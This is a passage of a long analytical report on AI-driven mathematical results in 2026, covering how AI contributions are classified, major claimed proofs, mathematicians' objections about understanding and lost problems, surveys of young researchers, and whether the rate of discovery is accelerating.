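The study treats a proof that AI found and a proof that AI helped to polish in much the same way, as long as the help was mathematical. VibeMathed, a public catalogue that had about 500 entries in early August 2026, makes finer distinctions:

| Level | What the AI contributed |
|---|---|
| AI-discovered | The central proof or object, which people then verified and wrote up |
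| AI co-developed | Essential, named steps in a proof that people led |
| AI-assisted | Other important help, such as building search tools or checking proofs |

Papers in which AI only edited text, drew figures or ran routine code don't qualify. A result can be AI-discovered without being autonomous, since people may have steered the AI towards the central idea.

Each problem also has a score out of 100 for how much mathematicians cared about it before it was solved. The Riemann hypothesis scores 100, the Jacobian conjecture 65, the unit distance conjecture 40, Erdős Problem 1196 15, and a typical Erdős problem 10. The editors chose these reference points and score other problems by comparison. The scores are opinions, but they separate a problem's importance from how impressive its solution looks.

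### Counterexamples are a minority

Counterexamples, such as the unit distance and Jacobian results, are a minority of AI's solutions. Of the 510 full solutions in the Gold Rush study, 329 (65%) confirm a conjecture and 181 (35%) refute one. Among the 50 oldest problems, 35 were confirmed and 15 refuted. The share of counterexamples was lower still in the autumn. Leech and colleagues put it at 21% of OpenAI's October results. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) puts it at about a fifth of AI results on the most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results.

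The claim is therefore wrong as it stands, but a weaker one may be true, that AI does especially well on problems solved by constructing an object, whether the object confirms a conjecture or refutes it. Some positive answers are constructions, such as the complex structure on the six-sphere. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis clearly is not, since it rules out infinitely many possible zeros at once. None of these counts separates constructions from other positive answers.

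### Recombined methods and new ones

In early 2026 Daniel Litt, who later helped to check the unit distance proof, told Epoch AI that AI models had not really solved problems that required creativity. When he asked them to prove something in algebraic geometry, they mostly searched the literature for it and perhaps added "one or two reasoning steps". He thought they were weak in number theory too. Experts still underestimated AI later in the year. The Chinese technology outlet DeepTech reports in *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) that a month before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Tao expected people and AI to find one together in about 2050.

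Many AI proofs combine known methods. The unit distance disproof and the non-sofic group are examples, and Roman Sauer found another in OpenAI's October release. A favourite trick of Sauer's is to replace a curved space with a related object from ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages. He and Sabine Braun used it in a paper on curvature, and Hannah Alpert extended the work in another. OpenAI's model used the trick and the two papers to solve two problems that, to Sauer, "could not be farther apart". Although Sauer already knew the method well, he called the solutions "deeply creative" in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026).

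OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture seems to contain something newer. The conjecture concerns connected networks in which every point must get one of k colours. Each link has a rule under which the colour at either end determines the colour at the other, such as "A is red exactly when B is blue". If some colouring obeys every rule, you can find it quickly by trying each colour for one point and following the links. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that the problem becomes hard when a few rules must be broken. For example, one task is to tell networks where some colouring obeys 99% of the rules from networks where no colouring obeys even 1%. The conjecture implies that, with enough colours, a fast method for this task would also give a fast method for 3-SAT.

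The conjecture implies limits on how well fast methods can solve many other problems. One is Max Cut, the problem of dividing a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A known fast method always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum. If the conjecture is true, no fast method can guarantee a higher percentage unless P equals NP.

Proofs of this type usually turn each colour into a long string of bits, then read a few of the bits to test whether the string is close to a valid one. The standard code, called the long code, turns each of k colours into 2^k bits. With two colours, the strings are 0011 and 0101. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes messages from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years towards a proof of the conjecture. She found the paper "horribly written" but said it "invents a completely new bizarre code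 with a noise test". She still suspected a more natural code might work. This was one expert's impression on the night of the release, and a closer reading may reveal a precedent for the code.

Litt had seen no sharp line between applying known techniques and inventing a new one, since a new technique could be a hundred old things put together. Nobody has counted how many AI proofs contain a new method, so the claim that AI *mainly* recombines known techniques is untested. But the autumn's results contradict the stronger claim that AI can only recombine them.

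### From neglected problems to central ones

The claim that AI succeeds on neglected problems had good support at first. The few Erdős problems that Aletheia answered in December 2025 had stayed open mostly because they had received little attention. Later results overturned this claim more clearly than the other two claims.

According to Xiaolei Wu, the group theory section of OpenAI's October list contained "almost all the major open problems in my field", with the Whitehead conjecture as one exception. Aaronson (2026) listed about a dozen results in computer science and related fields, and thought that any one of them could have been the "result of the year" in some area. One of them proves that a certain kind of shallow quantum circuit cannot determine whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. The question dated from 1999, and many of Aaronson's colleagues had been getting close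 to an answer.

In November AI systems also solved a central problem about the permanent. The permanent of a matrix has the same formula as the determinant, but with every minus sign changed to a plus. For the matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The minus signs allow shortcuts that a computer can use to find the determinant of an n × n matrix in about n³ steps. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, so the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any fixed power of n. Researchers have long seen this conjecture, known as VP ≠ VNP, as an easier problem to try before P versus NP.

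Anthropic released a proof on 23 November, and OpenAI released its own later that day, as Aaronson reported in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Anthropic's lower bound is slightly stronger. Leaving out a constant, it is n raised to the power (log n)^(1/3). The exponent grows slowly, reaching 2 when n is about 3,000 and 3 when n is about 5 × 10¹¹, but it eventually passes every fixed number. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, which is far more than the lower bound. The proofs do not cover number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0, because plus and minus are the same there and the permanent equals the determinant.

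AI still solves many minor problems. In the Gold Rush study, 36 of the records concern problems first posed in 2026, so not many people can have tried them.

### True, important, understood

Mathematicians who disagree about the value of AI results are often answering different questions. One is whether the theorem is true, another is whether it is important, and a third is whether anyone understands the proof. The answers do not always go together:

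| Result | Is it correct? | Was the problem important? | Do people understand the proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős Problem 728 | Yes, checked in Lean | Only slightly | Yes |
| Disproof of the unit distance conjecture | Yes, checked by experts and in Lean | Famous in its field | Yes |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Yes, checked in Lean | Central to computer science | Not when OpenAI released it |
| Riemann hypothesis | Yes, checked in Lean | The most famous of all | Only in part |

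A problem can be important in different ways. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen discusses the problem about entangled players that OpenAI solved in August. He spent a couple of years on such questions as a graduate student, and in 2016 he proved a weaker theorem than OpenAI's. He does not think the problem was close to the most important in his field, but he fell in love with it. Struggling with it taught him that he could solve hard problems, which the next student cannot learn in the same way from a published answer.

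### What an answer leaves out

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields Medallists published a joint declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories include Pierre Deligne, Peter Scholze, Maryna Viazovska and Tao himself. They accept that AI can solve major problems in many fields, but they object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a person who solved a famous problem almost always had a new insight, which other people then studied, simplified and taught. An AI company that treats solutions as a benchmark can produce them without any of this happening.

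The medallists also warn that hurried announcements leave no time to write up a proof properly or to credit earlier work. They propose no specific rules. They say that AI could improve mathematics, and that the outcome depends largely on the people who control AI.

In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues that understanding matters even to someone who only wants answers, because people who don't understand a subject often ask the wrong question, and a correct answer to it may not help them. Technical debt is a software term for the future work that a quick, messy solution creates. Cohn says AI proofs are often "math slop", full of long calculations and needless complications. They may contain new and important ideas, but someone has to extract them, and mathematicians get less credit for that than for the original discovery.

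Cohn contrasts this with Viazovska's 2016 solution to the sphere-packing problem in eight dimensions, a problem he had tried to solve for many years. Her proof was so clear that others could build on it. Within days, Cohn, Viazovska and three colleagues used her method to solve the problem in 24 dimensions.

Mathematicians have quickly made several AI proofs simpler or shorter. They simplified the unit distance proof within weeks, and Mazor and Pass reduced the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to 18 pages. But these were among the most prominent results of the year. OpenAI's October release alone covers 372 problems, and it is unclear who will rewrite the less exciting proofs.

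In a statement on the Navier–Stokes dispute, Buckmaster called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, reject the idea that AI is about to "solve" mathematics in the way people say it has solved chess and Go. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can use, and say a real solution must be both. Proofs used to be both because nobody could write a very complicated one without first understanding why the theorem was true.

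Experts apply the same standard to people. William Thurston's work on three-dimensional spaces contained a major insight, but critics complained in 1993 that its incomplete proofs could block progress. By that standard, later work can complete an AI solution. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came much closer to being a complete solution in November, when Lei and Ren published a simpler proof.

De Toffoli and Duede also argue that an AI system that answered every question people put to it would not have finished mathematics, however well it wrote, because mathematicians also invent concepts, connect distant fields and decide which questions are worth asking. Nicholas Williams made a similar point in his reaction to the October release, but added that it felt like the end of an era in which the ability to solve problems set mathematicians apart.

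### Whether AI uses up good problems

Tao also worries that AI is using up good problems faster than people can replace them. Willison quotes him as saying that companies are mining fruitful open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". The yes-or-no answer to the Navier–Stokes problem, for example, has no immediate practical use, so most of the problem's value lay in the methods people would have developed while trying to solve it. Tao adds that a rumour alone can now trigger a huge AI effort to "flatten" a problem before the original project reaches its potential. Researchers may then stop sharing promising ideas.

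Henry Wilton, who works on some of the group theory problems in the October release, argues that open problems give a field long-term goals and a way to measure progress, and that mathematicians built up this resource over decades or centuries. He expects that checking and digesting the new proofs will take months.

Three problems kept producing ideas after AI had solved them. The unit distance disproof led to a disproof of a version of the sum-product conjecture, the Jacobian counterexample led to families of similar maps, and at least eight papers followed the six-sphere construction. This is probably because people could work out the main idea within days or weeks, which may not happen when the proof is millions of lines of code. The danger to openness is harder to dismiss, because a rumour about Buckmaster and Alpöge's work prompted OpenAI to spend millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes.

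### Usefulness, and the case for refusing AI

Some people dismissed the October results as useless. Aaronson replied that he knew of no direct practical use for any of them. He gave the example of a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, which splits signals into frequencies. The old method takes about n log n steps, and the new one lowers the exponent of the logarithm from 1 to roughly 0.9999999999999. If the constant factor stays the same, this saves less than one part in a trillion for a billion data points.

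But he thinks people who dwell on this misunderstand how mathematics becomes useful. He wrote that once mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 results, they could do many new things with them, some of practical value. His defence of the results and Cohn's criticism therefore both depend on whether people come to understand them.

Experts differ more over what to do. Members of the Association for Human Mathematics (2026), which began in September, publicly promise not to work for AI companies or publish AI-generated text. They can also promise to keep AI out of their core mathematical work. The association argues that mathematical progress depends on expertise that people gain by writing and thinking carefully, and that automation undermines this. On 21 October it had 1,008 members, 654 of whom do research without AI, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens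 refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026).

The association condemned OpenAI's October release and said that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson called it "totally untenable" to say that nobody should use AI to solve open problems. He argued that such problems are open to anyone, that a ban would serve some mathematicians' careers without clearly helping the public, and that it would be impossible to enforce once ordinary subscribers had equally capable models. These are strong arguments against a general ban, but they don't apply to the members' promises, which restrict only the people who make them. Aaronson also wants mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better.

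Eminent mathematicians have responded to the companies differently. Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, both Fields Medallists, belong to the group that advised OpenAI on its October release. Neither was among the first 25 signatories of the declaration, though this does not mean they disagree with it.

### What surveys can and cannot show

Most of these opinions came from people who chose to publish them. Proofs and Prompts, a blog for mathematicians, invited short reactions two days after the October release to record "the community's gut feeling". The replies ranged from astonishment to anger. Tim Santens had thought a quasi-Riemann theorem was "complete science fiction", while Wilton accused OpenAI of damaging the mathematical community for profit. People with strong feelings are more likely to write in, so the replies are weak evidence of how common each view is. Hagen (2026) followed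 up with more detailed questions in *Informal questionnaire for researchers* and said that this was not a rigorous survey either.

Three graduate students at MIT gathered more systematic evidence about young mathematicians. Their questionnaire, first meant for their own department, spread to nearly 60 universities and drew 268 anonymous replies from graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. DeepTech reports that nearly 70% had become less inclined to stay in academic mathematics, and that more than three quarters said the pace of AI was draining their motivation. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76.3% expected more difficulty finding an academic job.

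More than half of the respondents who used AI for research said they disliked doing so, yet over 60% paid for a subscription themselves. About 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT, often because they feared falling behind.

The survey question, which Romero (2026) quotes in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, was about a change in the probability of continuing in academic mathematics, so the survey does not show that 70% plan to leave. Someone whose chance of staying fell from 95% to 90% could give the same answer as someone who had decided to quit. Worried people may also have been more likely to reply and to pass the questionnaire on. But the students collected the answers before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the mood may have worsened since.

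## Is mathematical discovery speeding up?

Famous open problems were solved at a much higher rate in the second half of 2026 than in any earlier measured period. As late as August, the evidence for a speed-up was weak. The cause is harder to establish, because AI models improved while companies were spending more on them and giving them many more problems.

### Thirty-two of the 100 most-discussed problems

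The clearest evidence comes from *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, which djbinder published on 2 December. It ranks open problems by how often research papers mention them and counts how many have been resolved. People and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

Thirty-two solutions in six months is an annual rate of 64, which is 16 times the old record for a year. The 34 years from 1992 to 2025 produced at most 31 solutions, so the recent rate is at least 70 times the earlier average. Six months of peak activity may not represent a full year, but even if nobody solved another problem on the list in the next six months, the year's total would be eight times the record. The pace can't last long, because at most 68 of the problems are left and they would run out in about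 13 months at this rate.

Ranking problems by mentions avoids picking them by hand, but mentions measure attention, not difficulty. Papers mention the Riemann hypothesis and the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) so often partly because they assume them to prove other results. Hard problems get few mentions if they have no standard name or belong to a small field. One result can also solve several related problems. The algorithm that refuted ETH refuted its stronger version too, so listing them separately would count two solutions.

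The comparison may also understate how productive earlier decades were. Papers stop discussing a problem as open once someone solves it, so a ranking based on mentions counted today may place a problem solved in 1995 lower than it stood at the time. Still, these effects would have to be very large to explain the result. Even if half of the 32 were duplicates and the ranking had missed half of the older solutions, the recent rate would be four times the record.

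ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems differently, using a statistical model to combine language models' pairwise comparisons of importance across 1,273 candidates. In the 6 October edition, 117 of the 500 problems are in number theory and arithmetic geometry, and only 34 are in combinatorics and discrete geometry, where AI had many of its early successes. Leech and colleagues reported that OpenAI's October release alone contained apparent proofs for 90 of the top 500. Both rankings therefore suggest that many of the solved problems were central. They are not fully independent, though, because a language model may rate a problem as important when its training data contains a lot about it.

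Counting solved problems also misses progress that has no single endpoint. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, calls the October release a watershed but says it made "barely a dent" on the general problems of the Langlands program. In Calegari's view, even solving every problem in the program would not "solve" number theory, just as the periodic table did not solve chemistry.

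### What METR found in August

METR had asked the same question four months earlier in *How much has discovery accelerated?*, using lists of problems that mathematicians had compiled long before. It took January 2026 as the earliest date AI's effects might appear and looked for a change of slope in each series. AI agents collected the data, and METR warns that it probably still contains mistakes. METR concluded that mathematics had probably accelerated, but that the solved problems on these lists were only weak evidence of this.

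They were weak evidence because the lists are short. Mathematicians resolved 13 of Ben Green's problems from 2019 to 2025. In the eight months after Green's revision of December 2025, there were three more results:

- Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro resolved Problem 44, which is about sieves.
- OpenAI's Astra answered half of Problem 100 by constructing a non-sofic group.
- Three mathematicians, Ma, Tang and Xu, resolved Problem 90.

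Even at the old rate of just under two results a year, there was about a one in eight chance of at least three in eight months.

The Open Problems Project, a list of 78 problems in computational geometry, seemed to show a slowdown. Mathematicians had resolved 17 of them, 13 by 2010 and only four since, all without AI.

The autumn results changed several of these lists:

| List | Problems | Resolved by August 2026 | Resolved in the autumn |
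|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert (1900) | 28 parts | 12, the last in 1998 | Riemann hypothesis |
| Smale (1998) | 18 | 5 | Riemann hypothesis, Navier–Stokes, strongly polynomial linear programming |
| Millennium Prize Problems (2000) | 7 | 1 | Riemann hypothesis, Navier–Stokes |
| The Open Problems Project | 78 | 17 | Strongly polynomial linear programming |

Mathematicians and AI systems solved five problems on Smale's list in 28 years, and then three more in eleven weeks. The lists overlap, so the table shows three separate results, not seven. Even so, METR's description of the Hilbert and Millennium lists as "too sparse" to show any effect of AI is out of date.

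METR also found that the number of combinatorics papers posted each month roughly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July. It does not treat paper counts as a measure of discovery, since a paper can contain very little that is new.

### Optimisation, and the one series that jumped

METR found no clear acceleration in seven measures of algorithmic efficiency. Software improvements have added about 50 rating points a year to the chess program Stockfish since 2013, and that rate has not changed recently. The optimisation software company Gurobi reported speed gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in its last four annual releases. AI made five contributions to a public contest to train a small language model the fastest, but they account for a fairly small share of the progress. In a similar contest for image recognition, an AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, which was not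 an unusually large improvement by past standards.

The seventh measure was the exponent of matrix multiplication. Between 2010 and 2024, people lowered the record six times, by a total of 0.0024. In October 2026, OpenAI lowered it by about 0.12, roughly 50 times as much, which made METR's finding on this measure obsolete.

The other six measures concern practical performance, which a theorem may not affect. For instance, the new linear programming algorithm will not necessarily make Gurobi's software faster. METR was surprised that progress on these measures had not sped up, because AI systems had set records on many individual optimisation problems.

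### The Erdős list and the dating problem

Bloom's list of Erdős problems is long enough to show a trend, but its totals are hard to interpret. The table combines figures from Quanta Magazine, Howlett, and Willems.

| Period | Change on Bloom's site | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 to August 2025 | 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" | About 6 |
| October 2025 to mid-February 2026 | AI helped to move about 100 problems to "solved" | About 25 |
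| August to 17 October 2026 | The number solved rose from 565 to 576 | About 5 |

The table is not a reliable measure of the pace of discovery. It shows a fourfold speedup over the winter and then a slowdown just as AI systems became much stronger, but most of the winter's changes came from searches that found existing solutions, and the autumn total probably lags behind events. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős had been resolved since August, more than the whole site's increase up to 17 October. More results have followed since. AIAIAI.FYI, a news site, cites the mathematician Gil Kalai as saying that OpenAI's papers of 24 November also settle the sunflower conjecture of Erdős and Richard Rado.

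The underlying difficulty is deciding when a problem was solved. Gemini found the answer to Problem 1089 in a 1981 paper, so the problem could be dated to 1981 or to the recent change on the site. Using the site's dates measures how fast people are clearing up the list. Using the date each answer appeared is closer to measuring discovery, but it requires a reliable date for every proof.

METR dated solutions by the year of the paper cited on Bloom's site, although Bloom warns against doing so. The resulting series rises in 2024 and again in 2026. METR credits the second rise partly to AI but has no good explanation for the first. The list also grew from 1,179 problems in February to 1,221 in October, and adding a problem that already has a known solution raises the solved total without any new discovery.

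A fixed group of problems that experts have checked beforehand, such as the 68 conjectures, avoids most of these difficulties.

### More attempts, more money or better models

AI systems are attempting more problems, but that appears to explain only part of the rise in results. Google DeepMind's Aletheia tried 700 problems in December 2025 and produced four new full or partial solutions. In October 2026, OpenAI reported solutions or progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, a success rate about 16 times as high. At Aletheia's rate, 4,000 attempts would have produced only about 23 results. This comparison is rough because the problems were different and outsiders had checked fewer of OpenAI's results.

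OpenAI spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes, so money clearly mattered there. Money explains less of the October release, in which the average result needed only the equivalent of a few hours of ChatGPT Pro. GPT-6 Astra outperformed slightly older models on FrontierMath Erdős, where every model had the same problems and spending limit. This is good evidence that the models themselves improved, but it does not show whether they were improving faster than before.

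METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the finding as roughly twice the earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's work on AI research probably caused most of the increase. But much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't assess the estimate properly.

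METR also measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

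Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, had already put the pace at tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The trend steepened months before the wave of solutions began, so it does not fully explain the wave.

### How steady progress can look sudden

A sudden rise in the number of solved problems could be a threshold effect. Suppose a model can solve any problem that would take experts less than a certain number of hours, and that this limit doubles every 3.6 months. If 100 problems would each take experts between 10,000 and 80,000 hours, the model solves none of them until its limit reaches 10,000. Three doublings, or about 11 months, later, it can solve them all. The count rises from 0 to 100 even though the limit has grown at the same rate throughout.

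Mathematicians have already removed the problems they could solve with reasonable effort from lists of open problems, so many of those left may be just beyond human reach. At some point, a small improvement in AI models is therefore likely to take them from solving almost none of these problems to solving many.

The unit distance conjecture gives some support to this idea, since GPT-5.5 needed only a small hint to disprove it. A count of solved problems doesn't distinguish between a model that needs one hint and a model that can't make any progress.

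A company that hides its failures makes its success rate look higher without increasing the number of problems it has solved. After OpenAI's ten results in August, Understanding AI guessed that the model had succeeded on at most 1–5% of the conjectures it tried, which would mean it tried at least 200 to 1,000.

The known delays in releasing results are too short to distort the trend much. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof three days after finding it, and Anthropic published its refutation of ETH after eleven days. Release timing could distort the trend more if companies saved up results for months and published them together, making a steady flow look like a sudden increase. Companies may also be withholding results, which would make the public count too low. According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of an Axios report, Scott Aaronson is "virtually certain" that AI companies have unpublished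 "bombshells" in cryptography.

A threshold effect, together with many more attempts, seems the most likely explanation. Models improving twice as fast could not by themselves turn less than one solution a year into 64. The following data would help to test each explanation:

| Explanation | What the data would show |
|---|---|
| Steeper capability trend | With the same problems and the same budget, each new model improves on the last by more than earlier models did |
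| More computing money | Older models solve the same problems when they get larger budgets |
| More problems tried | The number of attempts rises, but the success rate on similar problems does not |
| Selective disclosure | Dated logs contain many results that companies found months before release |
| Threshold effect | Models need steadily fewer hints on a fixed set of problems before they solve any without help |

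Anyone with enough money could run most of these tests on public models. Epoch AI has already given GPT-6 Astra extra attempts with larger budgets, and doing the same with older models would test the second explanation. Only the companies can disclose how many attempts their internal models made and when they got their results.

### Weaker results on work that needs judgement

Models have done less well on research tasks that a program can't grade. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested them on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and held them to the same standards as humans. The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye argue that ordinary benchmarks overstate what AI can do in a real job, partly because those benchmarks favour tasks that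 are easy to grade.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November, none of six newer and older models met the standard for employees on any of the tasks. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

Claude Fable 5.2 nevertheless scored 82%, 17 percentage points above the best score in October. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, the same as GPT-6 Astra. In the same month, GPT-6.2 Astra supplied the main ideas for a minimum spanning tree algorithm that researchers had sought for decades. So a model can make an important mathematical discovery without being any better than its predecessor at office research.

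METR saw a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Whether progress in mathematics carries over

Mathematics suits reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts. A program can compare a numerical answer with the correct one or check a proof in Lean, so training can include millions of attempts. There is no comparable test for whether a research plan is wise, and a biology experiment may take months.

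Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster AI progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Progress is uneven even between those two fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 for mathematics on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, but scored 164 for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

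There are also good reasons to expect some carry-over to other fields. The model that disproved the unit distance conjecture was a general-purpose system, and Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score. Discovery has sped up even more clearly in computer security than in mathematics. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 6 reported security flaws in all of 2025, and 39 by 5 August 2026. METR found evidence that AI had discovered at least 18 of the 39.

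Jacob Tsimerman thinks that people keep underestimating what AI will be able to do. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, he recalls people saying that AI could speak but would never do mathematics, and later that it could win contests but would never do research. He was therefore sceptical when others said that it would never build new theories. In the same article, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI was more cautious, saying that the evidence at the time fitted either a limit on AI's ability to produce original ideas or continued improvement.

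Security flaws are also fairly easy to confirm, so the security example does not settle the matter. METR's optimisation measures show that easy checking isn't enough to speed up a field. A program can score a chess engine or time a training run, yet neither field had clearly sped up by August. METR suggests several possible reasons, including how much people spend on each field, how hard it is for language models, and whether companies publish their findings. An AI company has good commercial reasons to announce a proof of a famous theorem but keep a faster training method secret.

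Tests like those of Epoch AI and METR are the most direct evidence on whether ability gained from checkable problems carries over to other work, because people grade the results by hand. If scores keep rising on work that companies do not train models for, the ability probably does carry over. So far, Claude Fable 5.2 has made a large gain and one other model has not improved, but the tests do not show why.

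### Forecasts that were too low and too high

AI disproved the unit distance conjecture just over three months after Howlett wrote in Scientific American, on 12 February 2026, that AI was "still nowhere near being able to solve major open problems in math". AI settled the Navier–Stokes problem within seven months of the article, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came about nine months after it. Howlett's description was reasonable at the time. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, from early 2026, Daniel Litt gave a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad as a good baseline for what the leading models could do.

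The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* went out of date even faster. In August it reported that the remaining Millennium problems were as far out of reach for AI as for people. OpenAI had already tried them with Astra and failed, though its researcher Noam Brown thought that more computing power might help. In early September, agents running on a newer model solved Navier–Stokes. Brown was right to expect progress, but the new model may have mattered as much as the computing power.

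In August, the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki overestimated the pace of discovery. In a forecast that METR quotes, he expected more than 1,000 proved conjectures a month at first, at least a million by the end of 2026, and solutions to about 99% of current questions. Starting from 1,000 in August, the monthly number would have had to grow more than fivefold every month to reach a total of a million by the end of December.

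With less than four weeks of the year left, the results are far below that. OpenAI's model reportedly made progress on about 9% of the problems it tried in October. Solving 99% of the Erdős problems that were open in August would leave about 7, but Bloom's site listed 645 as open in mid-October. Even among the 100 most-discussed problems, where AI has done unusually well, 32% were solved in six months.

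Naskręcki's prediction that people would understand few of the new proofs has held up better. Tao had similarly warned at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July that AI was very close to proving a major result that nobody could explain. Four months later, Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was such a case.
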